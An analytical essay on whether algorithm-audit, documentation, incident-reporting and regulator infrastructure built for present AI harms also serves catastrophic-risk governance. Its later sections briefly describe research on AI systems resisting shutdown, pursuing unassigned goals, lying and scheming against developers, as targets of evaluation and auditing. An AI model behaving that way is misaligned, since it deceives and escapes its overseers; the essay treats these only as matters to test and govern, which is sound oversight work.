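# Algorithmic accountability infrastructure and the governance of catastrophic AI risk

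## The argument and the terms it uses

Algorithmic accountability is the effort to make companies and public bodies answer for what their automated systems do to people. These systems score defendants, rank job applicants, screen tenants, match faces and decide what people see online. Publishing an accuracy figure is not enough to answer for them. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses "accountability" in its legal and political sense, in which somebody faces a judgement, with consequences, for how a system behaves and what it does to people.

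The field's central practice is the algorithm audit. Ojewale and colleagues trace the term to Christian Sandvig and his co-authors, who proposed it for methods of detecting discrimination on online platforms. The practice gained wider attention in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica into software that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. The reporters studied the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Only 20% of the people the software predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The reporters concluded that the software was biased against black people.

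Two years later, the MIT Media Lab published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis products. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show what official testers can miss. The US standards institute, NIST, had tested facial recognition products regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked that the products misidentified Asian and African American people at up to 100 times the rate for white men. Such outside investigations have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and redesigned products. Governments also began to write rules, and the first wave ranged from binding law to voluntary guidelines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the technology industry) and the Open Government Partnership launched a global study of these early rules.

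People who work on catastrophic risk start from a different worry, the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example through AI-aided weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. They focus on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment that governments started at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Loss of control means that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues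 judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this.

The 2025 edition of the same assessment also covered privacy, copyright, environmental impacts and bias, the problem that gave rise to the field of algorithmic accountability. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier and leaves those subjects to other bodies.

### Four components

Accountability infrastructure means the audits, documentation standards, incident reporting and regulator capacity that let outsiders check AI systems and act on what they find.

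An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard or claim, such as the yearly check of a company's accounts. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), financial and safety auditors both try to verify the audited body's claims, to reduce risk and to give others grounds for holding its managers responsible. An evaluation is a narrower test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Reading the thermometer in a restaurant's fridge is an evaluation, while comparing the reading with the legal limit and then checking last month's temperature log is an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but many people do not. Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that auditing, evaluation, impact assessment and assurance are often used interchangeably, to the point where the words may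 lose their meaning.

Documentation standards are agreed rules about what a developer must write down and share about a system, such as how it tested the system and where the system fails. The leaflet in a packet of medicine is a familiar example, and AI developers publish something similar, the model card or system card, which describes a system's properties and risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that documentation does not reduce risk directly, but lets other people understand a system well enough to prevent harm. Current AI documentation varies a good deal in content and quality, which limits its use for that purpose.

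Incident reporting is the collection and analysis of reports about incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For incident reporting systems, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists tools for collecting and filing reports, a filter against large numbers of spurious ones, and methods of analysing and responding to the rest at scale.

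Testers who examine a model before release look for failures they already anticipate, under controlled conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) presents incident governance as a way to catch the failures they miss, but it also records wide disagreement over what counts as an incident. Several public incident databases exist, but legal duties to report are patchy. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, raises doubts about how far that duty reaches. Reporting near misses goes a step further, and the scoring scheme in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses it separately from whether an official channel or a legal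 duty exists.

Regulator capacity is the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information that a public authority has for overseeing AI. An excellent food code does little if a city has two inspectors for ten thousand kitchens. Raji and colleagues found that American regulators did not have enough capacity to audit algorithms themselves. To address this shortage, a 2022 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks to assess devices that use AI.

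### Who audits whom

The restaurant example also illustrates the types of audit. In a first-party audit, the chef checks his own fridge. In a second-party audit, a hotel that buys his food sends somebody to check the fridge. In a third-party audit, the city's health inspector, who works for neither, checks it. Raji and colleagues give an AI counterpart for each: a company's own AI ethics team, a public body that has a product tested for bias as a condition of buying it, and the Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

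Sources define these labels differently. In 2018 Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. The AI Now Institute and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) class work by contracted vendors as second-party and reserve "third-party" for people with no contractual relationship to the audited company, so the Myanmar assessment would be second-party under their definitions. AI Now treats the ProPublica investigation as a model third-party audit. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that by convention it is not an audit at all. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) likewise reserves the term "audit" for work by examiners with formal access to the system.

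The dispute over terms reflects two properties that audits often fail to combine, independence and access. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that a company's own auditors can see internal documents and data but nobody can be sure they are independent, while outside auditors may have only public data. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to have both properties, and they report that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A developer that does give outsiders access can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The most useful definition here is probably the plainest one, that a third-party audit is an audit by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. Each audit can then be examined for how much the auditor could see and whether a fee from the developer compromised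 its independence.

### The five premises

Some writers argue that the governance of catastrophic risk needs the infrastructure that grew up around biased and faulty systems, and that the people funding AI safety left a gap by neglecting it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Governing catastrophic risk needs audits, documentation standards, incident reporting and capable regulators.
2. Present-harms advocates, meaning researchers and campaigners who work mainly on harms AI already causes, built much of what exists of these.
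3. What they built can serve the governance of catastrophic risk.
4. Safety donors, meaning foundations and funds that give mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI, gave it little.
5. Frontier governance therefore lacked capacity that it would otherwise have had.

Premise 1 has support from people with no particular stake in the present-harms agenda. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risk, asks for audits, licensing and continued monitoring of the most advanced systems. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, called for mandatory incident reporting at an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, and said voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient. The word "needs" makes the premise a strong one, though. Governing frontier developers may be impossible without officials who understand the technology but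 only easier with a public database of incidents, so the premise could be true of one component and only partly true of the other.

Premise 2 is a claim about history. Journalists and academics outside the audited companies did carry out the founding audits. But Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for AI audit work, including incident databases, and for-profit firms and governments made some of them, as did universities and non-profits. Safety audits also go back to the Industrial Revolution in Britain, and Brundage and colleagues take their lessons from finance, food safety, consumer products and aviation. An auditor of frontier developers could borrow directly from those fields and draw little on the work of present-harms advocates.

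The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The ProPublica reporters needed a set of risk scores and a record of what people did afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. The word "audit" covers both jobs, but the move from the need for audits (1) to the existence of audits (2) works only if some method, skill or institution transfers from one job to the other. Some components may transfer more easily than others. An agency's power to demand documents might transfer easily even if the kind of test for racial bias that New York City requires for hiring software barely transfers.

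Assessing Premise 4 requires the grant record and a choice of what to compare the grants with, since a grant can be large for a civil-society group but tiny relative to the donor's other spending.

Premise 5 is presented as a conclusion from the first four premises, but it does not follow from them. One can accept that governing catastrophic risk requires these components, that present-harms advocates built much of them, that their work carries over and that safety donors gave little, and still deny that frontier governance lost anything. Premise 5 also requires that more money from those donors would have produced auditors, standards and inspectors in time to matter, and it might not have. Brundage and colleagues name four obstacles to a working system of frontier audits: the need for quality standards, the small number of audit providers, weak incentives for companies to take part, and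 the lack of techniques for the most demanding audits. They call on philanthropists for funding in two of their eight recommendations, and most of the others are for governments to carry out.

However, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and concluded that many lack the resources their work requires, and Bogen lists sufficient funding, time and personnel among the conditions for a robust audit. So money was probably short in the accountability field. It is still unclear whether more money for that field would have reached frontier governance, or achieved more there than the work safety donors did fund.

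Someone can also accept other combinations of the premises without accepting them all. A donor who rejects the claim that present-harms work carries over (3) can admit to having given it little (4) and call that good judgement. A critic can show that regulators are short of AI expertise today without showing who caused the shortage, because legislatures set regulators' budgets and powers.

On the shared-capacity view, present-harms work and catastrophic-risk governance need largely the same accountability infrastructure. This idea underlies the joint policy proposals in Arnold and Toner's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024). On the separate-instruments view, catastrophic risk needs tests, access and institutions that present-harms work does not supply, so premise 3 fails for the parts that matter most. Some accountability researchers have an objection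 to sharing that would apply even if all five premises were true. The AI Now Institute argues that an approach centred on audits risks entrenching the technology industry's power, draws attention away from structural remedies and puts the burden of proof on the people with the fewest resources.

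## The case for one shared infrastructure

The shared-capacity view depends on what "same" means, and infrastructure can be the same in at least four ways: its law, institutions, people and methods. Cars and lorries share the first three but only some of the fourth. One traffic law covers both, in many countries one agency inspects both, and the same inspectors may check both. But a brake tester built for cars can't test a forty-tonne lorry.

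For AI, the same law would be a rule that binds both the maker of a hiring tool and a frontier developer, such as a duty to disclose test results. The same institution would be one regulator, incident database or supervisor of auditors that covers both. The same method would be a test or procedure developed for one kind of harm that also finds the other. The same people would be staff with the skills to move between work on the two kinds of harm. Each kind of sharing needs its own evidence, because a legislature can create a shared law by majority vote but cannot create a shared method that way.

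### Earlier proposals to bridge the two camps

The idea grew out of an argument among AI researchers in the 2010s over whether to focus on existing systems or much more powerful future ones. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides presentists and futurists and looked for activities that both could support without giving anything up. One was policy. Legal scholars who study today's AI have to learn some of the technology, and governments that regulate it need to hire people who already know it. Baum expected the knowledge and the people to remain useful when more advanced systems arrived. He pointed to American fellowships that temporarily place scientists and engineers in government, and he wanted permanent posts too, although he accepted that industry salaries would make them hard to fill.

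This is mainly an argument for sharing people. Baum also counted policies that set up AI governance institutions among those that would stay relevant as the technology changed, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* likewise stresses that such institutions can be quite durable. Durability is also a drawback, because an institution can keep a mandate that no longer fits.

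Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that policies and collaborations formed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They added that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on long-term risks. Their argument mainly supports sharing people, with each side learning from the other.

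In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the split between near-term and long-term concerns was badly drawn. The labels combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they are. An unjust scoring system in use today could affect inequality for a very long time, which makes it near-term in capability and long-term in impact. The labels also lead people to argue past each other. For example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom by citing a survey of experts who did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that clearer terms would make collaboration easier. This supports having one research community, but leaves open whether its members need the same tests.

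The argument for a shared law came from Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular measure, each for their own reasons, and set the deeper dispute aside. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a product of such agreements. They recommend this approach where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They do not ask the two communities to merge, and they accept that some projects will matter to only one of them. They also argue that existing rules may not transfer directly to new AI problems but often provide the second-best tool while better ones are missing.

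Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in such an agreement. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits. It is a stopgap, and rushing into it may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also be too vague to act on, like their example "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", whereas they consider a certification scheme with named safety tests useful. Vagueness can make an agreement brittle, since both camps can vote for a law requiring audits of high-risk systems and then disagree when a regulator has to write down the tests. The four areas Stix and Maas propose for cooperation are norms for research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and opaque tools for influencing citizens, and they do not include audits or incident reporting.

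### Six proposals for both camps

Arnold and Toner, who both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, brought the idea much closer to accountability infrastructure in August 2024. They call the two camps "doomers" and "ethicists", and somewhat apologize for the second label. They argue that both camps want AI regulation, but that technology companies and investors are winning in Washington while the camps attack each other. One venture capitalist's manifesto lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner therefore drew on their own research and conversations with advocates to look for policies that would satisfy each camp on its own terms. They admit that these policies would not be easy to achieve and are not a complete agenda.

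Arnold and Toner's first proposal is to build public-sector expertise through higher salaries, proper budgets and faster hiring. Even the agencies carrying out the October 2023 executive order on AI were typically underfunded and short of staff who understood the technology. Industry will outrun or manipulate officials who don't understand it, whether the subject is a tenant-screening tool or a model that could aid a cyberattack, so the shortage hurts both camps. This proposal supports the case for sharing people and institutions, and it is probably the easiest of the six to accept, because better pay and faster hiring help an agency recruit any kind of specialist.

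The second is measurement science, research into how to measure what AI systems can do and how they fail. In 2024 Arnold and Toner judged the existing techniques rudimentary by the standards of other sciences. Marketing teams could pick a few flattering numbers. Developers nearly always carried out the published risk assessments themselves, and they relied on red-teamers, people who probe a system to make it misbehave, whose work produced no reproducible metrics. People worried about discrimination need reliable numbers to show it, and people worried about dangerous capabilities need them to know when a model has acquired one. This is the closest Arnold and Toner come to proposing a method both camps could share. The camps would share general measurement practices, such as rules for reporting uncertainty, but they would still need different tests, because a data set of faces can't measure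 a model's knowledge of pathogens.

Arnold and Toner also propose third-party auditing, so that companies are not "grading their own homework". They suggest that federal agencies require a certificate from an independent auditor for at least some of the AI systems they buy. They also want an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the private firms that audit companies' accounts in the United States. An AI version could hold every auditor to the same rules on independence and evidence, while the tests differed from one kind of system to the next. The proposal therefore supports a shared institution without requiring a shared method, at least until the board has to judge the quality of a particular audit. Procurement rules would do less about catastrophic risk than about bias, because a certificate required at purchase does not cover a model that a developer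 is still using only in-house.

Arnold and Toner propose a public, government-funded system for tracking AI incidents, with investigatory powers like those in aviation, to replace reliance on volunteers who compile public reports. Advocates focused on present harms would get a record of who is being hurt and how. Many people worried about catastrophic risk believe that future systems will be scaled-up versions of current ones, or will at least share features with them, so the same record would give them early warning of how those systems might fail. If more capable systems fail in new ways, however, this second group would benefit much less than the first. Arnold and Toner expect serious opposition from industry, judging by the fight over disclosure rules in cybersecurity, and they think this is a place where joint advocacy could matter most.

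They would also require developers to disclose information about training data, internal test results and how the company manages risk. The duty would cover systems that affect people's rights or safety, and Arnold and Toner explicitly include frontier models. One statute could serve both a civil rights lawyer, who might start with the training data, and a biosecurity specialist, who might start with the internal tests. A separate commentary in the legal publication Lawfare supports a shared law on similar grounds, arguing that serious harms of either kind call for oversight at every major stage, from design and training to adjustments after release. Many steps against today's harms would therefore also be first steps toward regulating advanced systems, according to the commentary.

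The last proposal is to make developers clearly liable for the damage caused by unreasonably risky or harmful AI. Arnold and Toner think the two camps already agree on this in broad terms. They warn against repeating the delay in cybersecurity, where the White House took decades to endorse a similar principle. Liability law would also be shared by both camps, but it would probably serve them unequally. Someone wrongly refused a job because of a faulty system can sue a solvent company, but after a very large disaster the company might be able to pay for only a fraction of the damage.

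None of the six proposals requires one test to serve both kinds of risk. This makes Arnold and Toner's argument harder to refute than a claim about methods would be, but it limits what their case can prove about the audits and databases that advocates focused on present harms had already built. A government could adopt all six and still have to develop most of its frontier tests from scratch.

The alliance they want also depends on whether the camps compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) describes another possibility, that attention to one field raises interest in AI's effects generally and some of it spills over to the other. He cites two preliminary studies. One tracked several indicators of attention and resources after the open letters on extinction risk in spring 2023, and AI ethics appeared to gain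 substantially over the rest of that year. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics problems. Häggström, whose sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, notes that many other things happened in 2023 and calls none of this conclusive. The studies are still evidence against the claim that publicity for one camp must take attention and money from the other. They are weaker evidence about philanthropy, where a foundation's budget for a given year may well be fixed.

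### What the two fields' papers have in common

One can check whether the camps work on the same problems by looking at their publications. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers come from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since their founding in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers combine 383 from an earlier review with 1,397 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers.

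They first used software to map which terms and topics occur together. From this they drew up lists of 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety. One of the two then read the title and abstract of every paper in random order and assigned it up to three categories. The annotator did this once with only the list for the paper's own field and once with both lists. An ethics paper assigned to a safety category, or the reverse, counts as overlap.

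They highlight seven areas where the risks overlap. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain how models reach their outputs, that developers hide where their data came from, that benchmarks are unreliable and results hard to reproduce, and that governance is too weak. But the two fields often want different things from the same remedy. Ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep somebody accountable, while safety papers more often focus on keeping a system technically reliable throughout its life. Likewise, ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to help prevent failures. One disclosure law could serve both purposes, though the two groups would probably ask for different documents under it.

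AI ethics and AI safety overlap less on auditing than their shared vocabulary suggests. Ethics researchers have developed a broad range of governance methods, including bias audits. Safety researchers pursue related aims through risk assessment frameworks, supply-chain monitoring and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bias audits and safety cases both require evidence for a claim, but an expert in one could not immediately do the other.

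Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's better evidence for a shared method is that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both use red-teaming and techniques that highlight which parts of an input influenced an output. Both also use autoencoders, a kind of neural network that can pick out the concepts inside a model. Ethics researchers use them to find bias, while safety researchers use them to understand how the model works. However, safety researchers hardly ever use participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects, and ethics researchers do not yet study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

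The fields also seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the fields year by year. Safety papers have moved toward the average ethics paper, rather than the other way round. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. The apparent shift could also come from a change in where the safety papers were collected. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives 1 November 2023 as the cut-off for the earlier review, so every later safety paper comes from the laboratories and individuals that the two researchers chose to search.

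Other limits matter more for accountability infrastructure. An abstract may mention an audit without describing what the auditor did. Only one person did the coding, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have applied the categories the same way. The ethics half leaves out legal and governance research in other venues, where much of the writing about regulators probably appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh claim only that the fields share problems. They set aside whether to join the communities or reconcile their worldviews, and they leave open which institutions could bring the researchers together. The study therefore partly supports shared methods but offers little evidence for or against shared law or institutions.

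They do add an argument against staying apart. In what they call compartmentalized coexistence, one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Each field then risks rediscovering the other's ideas without citing them, and shared problems can go unaddressed. Duplicated work matters where skilled people are scarce, as they are in auditing. This drawback has to be weighed against the danger, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede, that compromise weakens governance.

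### Safety engineering as the common root

Kasirzadeh offers the most ambitious version of the shared-capacity view. Stix and Maas ask two camps to cooperate despite their differences, while she treats the safety of AI as one subject, the newest branch of the safety engineering developed for aircraft, nuclear power and medicines. Those fields build in redundancy, monitor continuously and revise their rules as evidence comes in. Applied to AI, this approach would set baseline requirements, including model cards and tests against deliberate attack, for any system in a "safety-critical or rights-critical" setting. It would also include a confidential database of near misses, modeled on aviation's. Interdisciplinary bodies would audit models, repeat developers' experiments and publish warnings, much as drug-safety committees do.

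Her proposals support shared law, shared institutions and, unlike most of the others, shared methods. In support, she cites the earlier review of 383 papers that she carried out with Gyevnár. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and roughly two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. This is good evidence that most safety research before late 2023 was practical engineering, but it cannot show that the same engineering would be enough for the worst cases, which few of those papers studied.

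Kasirzadeh answers the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligent ones with an analogy to aviation. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures, and she argues that AI deployment standards could develop the same way, even though AI poses fundamentally different challenges. The analogy works well for harms that start small and recur, which covers most of what present-harms advocates study and perhaps a good deal of cybercrime, but it works badly for a harm whose first occurrence is already a catastrophe, or for a technology that changes faster than inspectors can learn. Near-miss reporting is the part of her plan that best addresses this problem, because it lets institutions learn from narrowly avoided disasters, but it only helps if dangerous systems fail in small, visible ways before they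 fail in large ones.

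## The case that catastrophic risk needs its own instruments

Supporters of separate instruments can agree with Arnold and Toner that governments need better-paid technologists and a public record of incidents. But they argue that an auditor who used present-harms advocates' existing tools on a frontier model would learn little about whether it could help cause a catastrophe, even if those tools work well for present harms.

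*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) made an early case that catastrophic risk needs its own instruments. Its 21 co-authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes. Researchers could already test models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but very few tests addressed harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper proposed two new kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could contribute to such harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping somebody build a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown.

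They described this as "extending this toolbox", which suggests continuity with the older tests. They cited Raji's research on auditing when they called for external audits and for a safety team inside each company that is independent of the people building the models. They left out risks from models that do important jobs badly, where they expected existing tests to be most useful. That exclusion covers much of what present-harms advocates study, including facial recognition that misidentifies people.

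### Preventing the first occurrence

The ProPublica reporters could compare predictions with what defendants later did. Nobody can check a model's contribution to an engineered pandemic that way, because the outcome data would arrive too late.

*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, says systems that score people for jobs, housing or bail carry "concrete, common risks". It describes the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but with potentially catastrophic consequences. Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made the "speculative and remote" part out of date, but not the part about catastrophe. The paper also discusses what the 2025 International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. Rules written on thin evidence may turn out to be useless,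 while waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act.

Shevlane and colleagues therefore want testing to begin before the model exists. Developers would look for early signs in weaker models, test again at intervals during the training run, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying. In a mature system, a developer might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator before a risky run.

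Testing this early makes it hard to decide what to report. Buck, of Redwood Research, expects current risks to look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. An assessor could report on how well a developer is preparing for later risks, but that judgement rests on contested assumptions about the future. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. Meanwhile, he wants developers to adopt and keep revising rough "if-then" commitments, which name the safeguards a company must have in place if a model reaches a given capability. He acknowledges that mature industries do not manage risk this way. An auditor from an established field would find few settled standards to apply.

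Present-harms advocates also want to stop harm before it starts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is mostly about automated decisions, recommends testing before deployment and lists a decision not to deploy among the possible outcomes. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. A regulator with the power to withhold approval until a developer has run the tests could therefore use it against both present and catastrophic harms. The testing methods would still differ. A bias auditor can estimate an error rate from sample decisions, but a frontier evaluator has to forecast something that has never happened, and clean tests cannot rule out a rare disaster. Frontier governance would also need the legal power to halt a training run, which product rules do not provide.

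### What a model could do and what it tends to do

A bias audit measures how a system treats groups of people, for instance whether a hiring tool selects men more often than women, while a dangerous capability evaluation measures what somebody determined to cause harm could get a model to do. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it pursues harmful aims. The evaluator therefore has to draw out abilities that ordinary users never see, through careful prompting or further training, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator failed to do so. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

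Evidence about a model's intentions is harder to get. A model's output may include a statement that it does not object to being shut down, but an evaluator can infer little from this about what the model would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, explains in its report on third-party assessments that such tests can easily measure the wrong thing. Questions about pathogens may test only general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may test only skill at puzzles. The Forum describes three roles for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or they can lend specialist knowledge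 to the developer's staff. Few organisations can do this work, the Forum says, because few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. The report expressly excludes "broader AI auditing practices" and checks on legal compliance. The Forum represents the companies under assessment, and its account lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

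In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure the difference between the two kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each auditor could see inside the audited model, how many queries it could make and how large its own network was. In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a simple classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor's network was reasonably large, while access to the model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

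In another task the auditor had to detect lies by four language models, and access mattered more. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one inner layer scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers scored 0.90. The margin is narrow, and the researchers who built the data set had instructed the models to tell these lies. When the detectors with the most data and access were tested on kinds of lie they had not trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The experiment supports the claim that the two audits need different resources, but it also shows that the specialised instrument for lies is not yet reliable.

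Goyal and colleagues studied the tasks within one framework and recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. One law could do that with a separate schedule for each. Basic standards of evidence also apply to both types. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A well-trained experimenter could spot those faults without knowing about scheming.

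Buck narrows the disagreement further by separating generating facts about a model, for example by testing whether it can write malware, from analysing whether the available facts support a conclusion about risk. He thinks the two tasks require very different skills and finds it odd that Shevlane and colleagues, among others, conflate them. If he is right, the people who generate facts need specialised tests, but those who analyse the evidence could have much in common with auditors in other fields.

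Shevlane and colleagues objected that many AI rules apply to particular uses, such as the "high-risk" applications in the draft EU AI Act, although a model with dangerous capabilities could do harm even in a seemingly harmless setting. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, instead covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data. A law that applies only above a training threshold will miss a biased hiring tool, but one statute can cover both particular uses and models above a threshold, as the EU's eventually did.

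### Models that never reach a customer

According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. The report found that governance of this internal use "appears absent". Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this matters because companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers and use versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. Outsiders can learn about a released product from user complaints, news coverage and outside research, but they learn about an internal system only what the company chooses to disclose.

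Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules from 2025 and found gaps in all of them. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have given regulators enforcement powers only over systems that a company released. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use, but that coverage depends on the word "extensively", which neither law defines. Both have developers send the state confidential summaries without the underlying test data, and neither, as Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, provides for independent verification. The EU requires detailed reports on a model when it goes on the market, but relies mainly on a high-level safety framework for systems that stay inside the company.

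On legal powers, the best argument for separate instruments concerns models inside a company's own laboratory. The founding audits of algorithmic accountability started from a product or a set of decisions that outsiders could observe. With an internal model, an outsider first needs the right to know that it exists. Kwon and Casper take their examples of stronger oversight from other industries. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

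The shared-capacity reply is that secret use harms ordinary people too. Job applicants may not know that software scored them, and a California bill from 2025, AB 1018, would require companies to tell people when an automated system makes an important decision about them. Kwon and Casper also warn that a company could give a powerful internal system full access to detailed data on the behaviour of the company's users, which should concern a privacy campaigner as much as a safety researcher. So both camps could want inspectors with a right to enter, even if each camp would look for different things.

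Companies could also use existing audit institutions to address catastrophic risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies professional internal-auditing standards to controls against such risk and covers what auditors should examine, how often, and how much sensitive information they need. The paper is good evidence that an audit institution can be adapted to this purpose, but weaker evidence for the shared-capacity view, because the standards come from the internal-audit profession, which present-harms advocates did not build.

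### Information that has to stay secret

The early bias audits were effective largely because they were public. Gender Shades could embarrass companies into improving their products because anybody could read the results. Publishing a data set of faces raises privacy problems, but it does not help anyone make a pathogen. Shevlane and colleagues list several ways that publishing a dangerous capability evaluation could do harm. The result may advertise a new kind of weapon, other people may train their own models on the test questions, and the techniques that drew out a dangerous ability may work on similar models.

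The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it, and wants developers to share only the minimum necessary. It adds that outside help may be particularly useful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. Secrecy affects who can do the testing more than how it is done, since a newsroom or university laboratory can hardly run classified tests. This is one argument for government testing institutes.

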